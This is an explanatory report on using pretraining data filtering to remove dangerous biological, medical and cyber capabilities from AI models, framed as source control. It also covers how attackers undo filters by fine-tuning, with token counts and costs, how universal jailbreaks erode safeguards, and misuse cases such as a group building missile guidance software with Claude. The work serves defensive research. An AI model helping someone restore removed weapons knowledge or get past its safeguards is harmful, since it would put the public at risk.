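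The best defence can depend on whether the defender faces chance or an opponent. According to Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, a defender facing chance should concentrate resources where they have the most effect, while one facing an opponent should spread them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites.

Suppose there are two routes to harm. Without protection, route A would cause 100 units of damage and route B would cause 90. The defender has six units of protection to divide between them, and each unit reduces the damage by 10 on route A or 15 on route B. If both routes are equally likely, the best plan is to put all six units into B. The damage is then either 100 or zero, an average of 50. But an opponent who sees this plan will choose A and cause 100. Putting four units into A and two into B leaves 60 on each route, which is the best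 the defender can do against that opponent.

Indoor-air guidance can safely recommend starting with the most effective measure because pollutants do not look for gaps in the defences. Following the same advice against AI misuse could leave one route very well protected and another open to anyone who looks for it. The example assumes an opponent who knows the defences and always picks the most damaging attack, which the National Academies describe as a very conservative assumption for the defender. Many people who misuse AI know less and give up sooner.

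### Answers can be copied and knowledge does not run out

Halving the concentration of a pollutant halves the amount a person inhales, but information does not work by dose. Once someone has a correct set of instructions, they keep it even if the model refuses their next 99 requests. They can also post it online, where thousands of people who have never used the model can read it.

Anthropic's report describes a weapons engineering group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude. The ban stopped further help, but the group could still use what it had already made.

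A language model does not run out the way the formaldehyde in a board eventually does. Answering a request leaves the weights unchanged, so the millionth person to ask can get as good an answer as the first.

A model's answers can help to build another model. Anthropic says that operators it links to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. At the peak, they collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day. This did not reduce Claude's own abilities, and Anthropic cannot control any ability that passed to the new models.

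An answer can still lose its value. Instructions for exploiting a software flaw become nearly worthless once everyone has installed the fix. But that depends on people writing and installing fixes, not on how many times the model has given the answer.

### Where the emission picture still fits

Bengio and colleagues distinguish misuse from malfunctions, such as false answers. Accidental harm to ordinary users behaves much like an emission. If a model gives dangerously wrong answers to one in 100,000 medical questions, a million questions produce about ten such answers. Halving the error rate reduces that to about five, because ordinary users do not try harder to get a wrong answer.

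Jones and colleagues similarly assume in their forecasts that test requests and later requests come from the same mix, and their simulated attackers do not adapt. These assumptions fit ordinary users better than determined attackers. Ordinary users may also change their behaviour, for instance by checking answers less often as errors become rarer, but they have no reason to seek out the remaining errors.

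Extra effort deters some people who intend harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They compare the time a harmful project takes with the time a novice is willing to spend on it. Safeguards add to the time needed.

Suppose 100 novices a year start a project that takes ten weeks with an unguarded model, and 25 of them are willing to work that long. If getting round the safeguards takes another ten weeks and only five people are willing to work for 20 weeks, successes fall from 25 to five a year. In this example, the extra effort reduces misuse, and nobody makes more attempts to compensate.

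This calculated protection depends on attempts being independent, with each attacker having to find their own way past the safeguards. But a universal jailbreak, a method that gets full answers to any question, can spread to everyone at once. If one does, the extra ten weeks shrink to almost nothing, and successes return to 25 a year.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens when such a method suddenly appears. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because harmful projects take time. The developer could use those months to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

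People may also need materials and skill to cause harm with a model's answer. The group in Yemen already had expertise and hardware, yet its test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. This barrier is lower for cyberattacks, where the main equipment is a computer and the model can supply much of the skill. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that low-risk and high-risk actors now differ in how well they coordinate the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. The need for materials and skill may therefore offer little reassurance about cyberattacks, even if it does about rockets.

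### What counts as the source

In AI misuse, the source could be the training data, the model or the person with harmful intent. Murray and colleagues use "source of risk" for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and also for deployment conditions.

Only removing the source brings the concentration in a room to zero, but the expected harm from misuse is zero if any one of the four factors is zero. Removing the attackers would work as well as removing the model's ability to help them, so the mathematics alone does not determine which factor to target. It is more useful to ask which factor someone can actually bring close to zero and keep there.

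A developer often cannot identify the person who intends misuse, although that person may seem the obvious source because no misuse happens without them. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to obtain goods for Russian defence customers. Each request, such as a price enquiry or a tender document, looked mundane on its own. The company concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. People with harmful intent are like infectious occupants whom a building manager cannot pick out and send home.

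Withdrawing the model would stop all misuse of it but also end its legitimate uses, and people could turn to other models. Training data has the advantage that the developer chooses it before anyone makes a request. If a model has not learned a dangerous capability, the developer does not need to guess who is asking or why, and repeating the request does not help an attacker. This is the best reason to treat the data as the source, although it fails if the attacker can supply the missing knowledge. Accidental harm is a simpler case because no one intends it, so the source must lie in the model or its training.

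Anthropic instead argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Restricting access leaves the knowledge in the model, so it is closer to the exposure control in EPA's older guidance than to source control. It works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

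## Pretraining experiments that remove dangerous knowledge at the source

The most direct test of source control in AI is to pretrain the same model twice, once on all the text and once without the dangerous material, and compare the two versions' knowledge. Five studies did this between August 2025 and November 2026. Pretraining is expensive, so four used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Anthropic, which ran the fifth, did not give its model's size.

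### Removing documents about dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions.

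The researchers wanted the filtered models to do badly on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous expertise. One question is about which engineered viruses efficiently carry genes into cells.

The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 terms, which a language model picked out of scientific papers related to the test. Documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage, a small classifier that estimates whether they contain the target knowledge. About 92% of pretraining documents never reach the classifier, so filtering all the data added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

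The blocklist flags many harmless documents because it includes terms such as "memory B cells" and "bioinformatics" as well as the names of viruses. In a test on labelled papers and web pages, it flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The study's strong filter used the blocklist alone and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. Another version ran the classifier on the flagged documents and removed only those scored as more likely relevant than not, which were 0.94% of pretraining documents. The strong filter therefore probably discarded several harmless documents for every relevant one. The weak filter used the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion tokens and added the classifier, at a more cautious setting, for the last 50 billion.

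| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, hard-to-guess questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | – |

The table has two WMDP rows because models can answer many of the original test's questions without the knowledge it is meant to measure. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models chose the right answer to 405 questions, about a third of the test, from the answer options alone, so the researchers removed those questions. For the second row, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the four options together, and counted the most probable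 answer as its choice.

The strongly filtered model scored no better than guessing under the second method. Under the first, it still scored 10.4 points above guessing, compared with 18.0 for the unfiltered model, so the filter removed only 42% of the margin. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would help even a model that knows no virology. They also checked whether the filtered model was less used to the format. Extra practice on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points, so the gap remained.

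Harmless abilities changed little. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average by half a point. The weak filter's higher average came mostly from a seven-point rise on one test, predicting the last word of a passage, and that rise may be little more than variation between training runs. However, the researchers' claim of no observed damage covers only abilities unrelated to the filtered subject. A filter that removes papers on memory B cells could well make a model less useful to an immunologist, and general tests would barely show the loss.

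The filter's low cost matters for the comparison with indoor air because one objection to source control in AI was its expense. Testing whether a filter works is still expensive, since each version needs its own pretraining run. The computing contract for this study's pretraining was $476,000, and the researchers did not try to make the models competitive.

### A one-third reduction, and the filter that failed

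Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a broader target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful capability. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from measuring both scores against the 25% that guessing would achieve:

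(30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 5.8/8.7 = 0.67.

The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin above guessing. If each model answered some questions from learned knowledge and guessed the rest, the unfiltered model answered 11.6% from knowledge and the filtered model 7.7%.

Subtracting the guessing rate is reasonable, since random guessing would score 25%, but it makes a small difference look large when the starting score is low. The filtered model would answer about three fewer questions correctly out of 100. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The researchers tried several settings of the filter and highlighted one, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. Because even the unfiltered model scored so close to the guessing rate, the experiment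 provides little evidence about how the same filter would affect a model that could answer most of the questions.

At that setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in harmless abilities, including school and college chemistry and biology. The results for mathematics were noisier across all settings.

Their comparison of filters is at least as informative as the headline figure. They had no labelled documents to test the filters on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The standard model wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. They then scored each filter by F1, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions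 about what to flag, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining dataset, so the researchers ran the small classifier on everything and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The two-step filter slightly raised the model's score on the harmful questions. The small classifier alone worked better and produced the 33% result.

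The researchers give two likely reasons. The first is that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. An exam answer is plainly about one topic, whereas a web page might mix the history of a weapons programme with chemistry that any student learns. The second is that the idea of harmful content may be too subtle to capture in a short set of instructions, while a classifier trained on examples can learn distinctions that the instructions leave out. The experiment used Sonnet only as a second step, so we don't know how it would have done alone. But a developer who trusted the synthetic scores would have spent more on a filter that achieved nothing, and the researchers found the problem only by pretraining a model on the filtered data.

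### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. For instance, a token filter can take the words about salmonella out of an article about growing vegetables in water and leave the rest.

The researchers tried two versions of token removal. In one, the unwanted tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the tokens. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any dangerous ability, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount,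 removing tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did.

Their most striking result is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times for token replacement at 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The slowdown starts from the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. The researchers measured the filtered model's loss on medical papers and worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. Then

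slowdown = training computation of the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that an unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the training would predict medical text equally well.

The number is so large partly because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss 56% higher. Token replacement looks over 200 times better when measured in computation, but only about three times better in added loss.

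The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. The researchers' models spanned a factor of roughly 100 in training computation, so the figure probably depends on extending the unfiltered trend well below the smallest model. An attacker restoring the missing medical knowledge would also start with a model that already handles language and neighbouring subjects, so the figure doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need.

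More ordinary tests support the direction of the result. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced biology scores, but there was no noticeable loss outside medicine and biology. The researchers also asked common health questions, and one model answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. With Claude judging the answers, correctness fell at least tenfold with token filtering and by less with document filtering.

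A model that doesn't know medicine can still write confident sentences about it, so a developer would want it to decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse these questions and answer everything else. The model with token replacement refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many others. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. How a developer filters the data can therefore affect how well later safeguards work.

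Both kinds of filtering produced a larger slowdown in larger models. If that continued, source control would become more effective as models grew. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

### When the labels are wrong

Some passages will always get past the filter, because no classifier labels everything correctly. Rathi and Radford tested how much this matters by flipping some of their labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter partly made up for a poor classifier, but it did more damage to other abilities.

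Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried a method designed to tolerate labeling mistakes. They kept the unwanted text in the training set but reserved a small group of the model's parameters for it. Text that the classifier labeled as unwanted could change only the reserved parameters. Clearly harmless text trained the rest of the model with the reserved parameters switched off. All other text could change both groups. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which deleted what those parameters had learned.

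The method helps with missed documents because the reserved parameters gradually specialise in the unwanted subject. Once they have begun to store it, further text on that subject mostly changes them rather than the rest of the model, even if the text is unlabelled. Deleting these parameters at the end therefore also removes much of what the model learned from the missed documents.

The researchers first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, went unlabelled. The finished model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With ordinary filtering, this share is 100% by definition, because a missed document trains the model like any other. The share also fell as the models grew from 8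 million to 64 million parameters.

English and Spanish are unusually easy to tell apart, so the second experiment is more relevant. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed articles on biology, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of ability in other subjects, their method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It needed about 5 or 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

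The model learns the unwanted material before the developer deletes it, so this is not strictly source control. It is closer to building a room around the source and then demolishing the room. The developer can also keep a copy of the model from before the deletion, which could serve trusted users such as medical researchers. The evidence is still thin. The models were too small for a test like WMDP, so Shilov and colleagues judged them by loss alone.

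### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

A developer who releases a model's weights also has to consider people who retrain it. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to give a model a capability that its developer withheld. Researchers measure it by fine-tuning the model on text about the missing subject and recording how much text it takes to reach a chosen level of performance.

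O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 scientific papers, about 305 million tokens and 10,000 training steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. Before any fine-tuning, the two methods suppressed the target knowledge about equally well, but the filtered models resisted the attack far longer. Even harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text soon undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

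The version of the paper that O'Brien and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2026 keeps the main results and the discussion of whether 10,000 steps is enough. In absolute terms, it is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. Anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run 10,000. The researchers think getting good text to train on would be harder. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in, though nobody knows how good the text has to be.

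*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), the newest of the five studies, aims to make attacks even harder. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on one of the removed documents, making its words less probable. O'Brien and colleagues had earlier combined filtering with added documents full of false biology, but this didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

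At 1.03 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The model with filtering and suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, suppression increased the requirement only about threefold. The researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but with the original setting, suppression had already increased the requirement 13-fold at 521 million parameters. Suppression had little effect on performance in other subjects, though performance in biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

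The absolute numbers are less reassuring. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, 0.10 million tokens is about the length of one short novel, and 2.09 million is about the length of 20. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every method they tested failed within the budget they gave the attacker.

| Study | Largest model attacked | How the study measured recovery | Fine-tuning text |
|---|---|---|---|
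| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Document filtering: still resisting after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology | Document filtering: 85 to 92 million tokens; reserved parameters: 92 million; unlearning: 13 million |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Loss on medical papers | Document filtering: 1.5 times as much as unlearning; token replacement: 13 times as much |
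| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | Document filtering: 0.10 million tokens; token replacement: 0.23 million; filtering with suppression: 2.09 million |

In the table, unlearning means training a finished model to suppress a subject. It was easier to undo than filtering in the two studies that compared them. The reserved parameters resisted tampering for as long as the strict filter did, so their advantage is that they handle wrong labels better and do less damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

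The figures for document filtering range from 0.10 million tokens to more than 305 million, so tamper resistance depends on how researchers measure it. The attacker's skill explains part of this range. Glarou and Jaggi gave each model the training settings that restored its performance fastest, and a less careful attack would have made the same model look more resistant. Tests of this kind can show that a model is easy to tamper with, but they can't prove that it is resistant, because a better attack may always exist.

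The text used to measure the attacker's progress also matters, probably more. Shilov and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology, and the attacker had to match its performance on the same kind of text. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the attacker had to match the unfiltered model on research papers, although that model had learned medicine from educational web pages. The attacker's model may be able to learn the style and vocabulary of papers from a small sample, which would lower its loss without teaching it much medicine. Catching up on factual questions would be harder, which fits the far greater resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found.

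The choice of measure can change which method looks best. On medical papers, Glarou and Jaggi's suppression resisted the attack nine times as long as token replacement. On medical exam questions, the two methods performed equally by the end of the attack. The exam questions are the better guide to misuse, because an attacker wants correct answers rather than text that resembles a journal article.

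Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover the removed knowledge after either filtering or unlearning. That share fell more slowly with model size for filtering than for unlearning. Filtering's lead over unlearning may therefore grow with scale, even as filtering takes relatively less fine-tuning to undo.

For an open-weight model, the main practical barrier is therefore getting hold of the text that was filtered out. Filtering could stop all but the best-resourced attackers if that text is secret or scattered, but if it is in a public archive, an attacker can download it and train the model on it. A company that keeps its weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune on such material has much less need for tamper resistance, though its users can still get around the filter in a simpler way.

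### Supplying the missing information in the request

Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use those facts if someone supplies them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers that the filter was meant to exclude. They asked the models each question twice, once on its own and once with the abstract attached. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Low-emission boards have the same limitation, because they don't prevent fumes from a tin of solvent that a resident brings home.

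Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them worse at using the abstracts, but an attacker who also fine-tuned the model could overcome both defenses.

How serious this is depends on what the user could have done without the model. The researchers note that if a search tool can find the information, a person usually can too, so the model adds little. This applies to their questions, because they had asked for ones that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract in hand. The argument is weaker for someone who can find 200 papers but can't understand them or work out how they fit together. That person would need the model to supply the understanding, and the experiment did not test whether a filtered model could.

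Because models can use information supplied to them, a company could train one without the sensitive material and connect it to a specialist database only when a trusted user, such as a vaccine laboratory, logs in. The model would then be useful to that laboratory without having the same knowledge in every other conversation. This works only for privately served models.

### From stand-ins to real misuse

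None of the five studies measured whether filtering would stop anyone from building a weapon, because researchers can't publish a test made of real weapon designs, and small models would fail it anyway. Without filtering, O'Brien and colleagues' models, the largest in the four academic-style papers, scored 53% on the full WMDP biology test, while Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary open-weight model of similar size, scored 72%. A leading model trains on far more text and can learn more from each passage, so a filter that misses 2% of relevant documents might leave it with much more of the dangerous knowledge than it left these models.

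Medicine and biology are also imperfect stand-ins for weapons knowledge. They are large subjects with plenty of labelled examples, while weapons knowledge, as Shilov and colleagues acknowledge, is much rarer in ordinary text. Rarity might make filtering easier, because there is less to remove and less for the model to learn from. But it could also make the classifier worse, because there are fewer real examples to train it on. Anthropic's trouble with synthetic documents suggests this is a practical concern.

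Multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP mostly test whether a model can recognise a fact. Building a weapon also takes planning, laboratory skill and the ability to work out why something failed. A WMDP score can't distinguish between a model that has lost many facts but kept most of those abilities and one that has lost a few crucial facts and become almost useless to an attacker.

The evidence is weakest for agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. None of the experiments gave a model a search engine or a multi-step task. The results with attached abstracts suggest that an agent with web access could look up much of what the filter removed, and might also work out things it never read. Filtering should still help when the information is hard to find or the agent doesn't know what to search for, but none of these studies measured how much.

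Experiments also lend some support to the doubt that Ziosi and colleagues raised about removing tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had pretrained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and substantially easier to mislead with a few examples of bad answers in the request. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a few documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost anywhere. Both models were small, but the explanation fits the pattern across the studies.

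### What developers disclose about their own filtering

Filtering for safety is already common in industry. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found public documents from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic that mentioned it, but none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. In early 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories used basic data filtering, citing company documents from 2024 and 2025.

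Chen and colleagues' post discloses more about its methods than those references do, but it describes an experiment, not the training of a released Claude model. It also gives no figure for the share of documents the filter removed.

Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than ordinary text, have been more specific. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

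A developer's statement that it filtered a commercial language model's training data is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic could truthfully have said the same of a model trained with its two-step filter, which did not reduce the model's harmful knowledge at all. To judge such a claim, outsiders would need at least the share of text removed, scores for matched models trained with and without the filter, and the results of an attempt to train the knowledge back in.

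## Capabilities that return or were never in the data

Source control requires an identifiable source. Virology and medicine fit this fairly well, because the knowledge is written down and a filter can find much of the text. Other dangerous capabilities don't come from any specific text, or they come from the same text as almost everything else the model learns.

Suppose a filter removes 98% of the relevant documents. A specific fact, such as a detail of a laboratory procedure, may appear in only 50 documents, so one would remain on average, and the model may never learn it. But millions of documents use a general skill such as finding mistakes in computer code. If ten million do, 200,000 would remain, which is plenty to learn from. A filter also can't remove a discovery that the model makes itself, because no document contains it.

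### Protein models: a filter that works but is cheap to undo

Proteins are a good subject for testing filters because public databases label each protein with the organism it comes from. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions pretrained models with the widely used ESM-2 design. The models had 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters, and each trained on about 315 billion tokens.

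The researchers compared unfiltered data with four levels of filtering. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up only 0.11% of the entries. The next removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the one after that from all viruses. The widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms, bringing the total to 4.8%. The researchers tried only the two widest filters at 3 billion parameters.

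The models were tested on filling in hidden letters in protein sequences, ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, and predicting which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds. Filtering made the larger models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, and the damage generally grew with model size. The mutation rankings were scored by their correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Filtering lowered this correlation by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion, with no clear effect on smaller models.

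Removing viruses from the training data barely changed performance on other proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viruses improved at ranking non-viral mutations 99% as much as the unfiltered models did. For viral mutations, they improved only 36% as much, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%.

These averages combine very different results for different viruses. Retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models performed best, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's decline in filling in letters. They were also the only family with a clear drop in performance at ranking mutations. Filtering can't lower performance much where it was already poor, so the averages may overstate the protection against other viruses.

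The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table gives the computation this took in exaFLOPs (10^18 arithmetic operations each). The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Filling in hidden letters | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under 0.15 |
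| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | Under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive recovery took the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Every model recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the pretraining amount. Recovery slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

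Recovery takes more training tokens in larger models, which the researchers think could become a real obstacle at much larger sizes. The larger models learned faster from each training step, which the researchers had expected would reduce the number of tokens needed, but filtering had also left them further behind.

Recovering an ability takes more computation in larger models partly because they use more computation per token. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computation needed to recover the first ability rose by a factor of three to six. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computation per token, so the number of tokens changed by a factor of only 0.7 to 1.4. The number of tokens rose more clearly between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

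Language models don't show the same increase. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less text to recover, as a share of pretraining. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing document filtering took 0.13 million tokens for a model with 113 million parameters and 0.10 million tokens for one with 1.03 billion. This may be because medical writing shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with the text that the filter kept, while viral proteins have less in common with other proteins.

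Even if the protein trend continued, the protection would be limited. If recovery always took 0.4% of pretraining computation, undoing the filter on a model that cost $100 million to pretrain would cost about $400,000, which would stop a hobbyist but not a government. Like the researchers' estimate, this figure excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data. They consider this reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public.

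Some of the ability also came back without any viral data. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, chosen to be unlike the training data, the same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The model had probably become better at predicting the effects of mutations in general, which doesn't depend on viral training data. But the unfiltered model improved more with the same training, so the missing viral sequences still mattered.

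The researchers ran each pretraining setup only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. They expect longer training to increase the filter's effect. They also measured abilities that could contribute to harm, not harm itself.

### Adding viral data back to Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open had already used this kind of filter in released models. The protein study found that ESM3-open became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss elsewhere. This shows that the filter worked on the model as released, but not how well its effect would last after retraining.

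In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model, on genomes from the group of viruses that its developers had excluded from its training data. Its predictions about mutations improved from almost useless to nearly as good as those of an ESM-2 model trained without a viral filter.

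They also left some viruses out of the fine-tuning data to test whether the model could handle them anyway. Its ability to predict genetic sequences carried over well to an excluded species when the data included others from the same genus, but much less to an excluded genus. Excluding a single species therefore achieves little if its close relatives remain in the data.

Evo 2 contained some useful information before any fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues used a small set of laboratory results to fit a simple formula to the numbers the model computes internally. The formula predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the ESM-2 model did, although Evo 2's ordinary output had suggested that it contained almost no information about them. Testing only a filtered model's output can therefore miss what the model has learned.

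The researchers describe the correlations as modest and do not consider Evo 2 a real-world threat on this evidence. Nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back. The protein study avoids this problem because it pretrained filtered and unfiltered models side by side.

### Inference from scattered evidence

A model might also work out a missing fact from the documents that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested this by giving five cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was fine-tuned on statements about the distance and direction between these cities and known ones. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not simply copy the answer from a nearby city.

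None of the training statements identified the cities behind the code names, but the distances from a few known cities are enough to locate a point on a map. The fine-tuned models named the country, the city and a typical food more accurately than a comparison that mixed up the code names, even though their prompts included none of the distances.

In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions at all.

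The city experiment was also much easier than recovering dangerous knowledge would be. The models received about 5,000 clues for each city, all of them relevant. They already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, so they only had to connect a new name to a familiar place. A model reconstructing a weapon design from chemistry papers would have far fewer clues, scattered among irrelevant text, and would have to work out a design it did not already know.

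Later experiments found that models can also generalise about behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several. In one, models fine-tuned on insecure code could say that their code was insecure. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it came from that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examined whether models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. These are real inferences, but much smaller steps than rebuilding a technical subject.

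A filtered model that seems to have inferred something may instead have learned it from text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford note that early language models sometimes had knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data, and that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents. Developers should check for such text before concluding that the model worked something out.

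### Hacking and ordinary programming

Cybersecurity is harder to filter than virology because hacking uses the same skills as programming. Someone who can trace how a program handles memory can repair a flaw or write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in.

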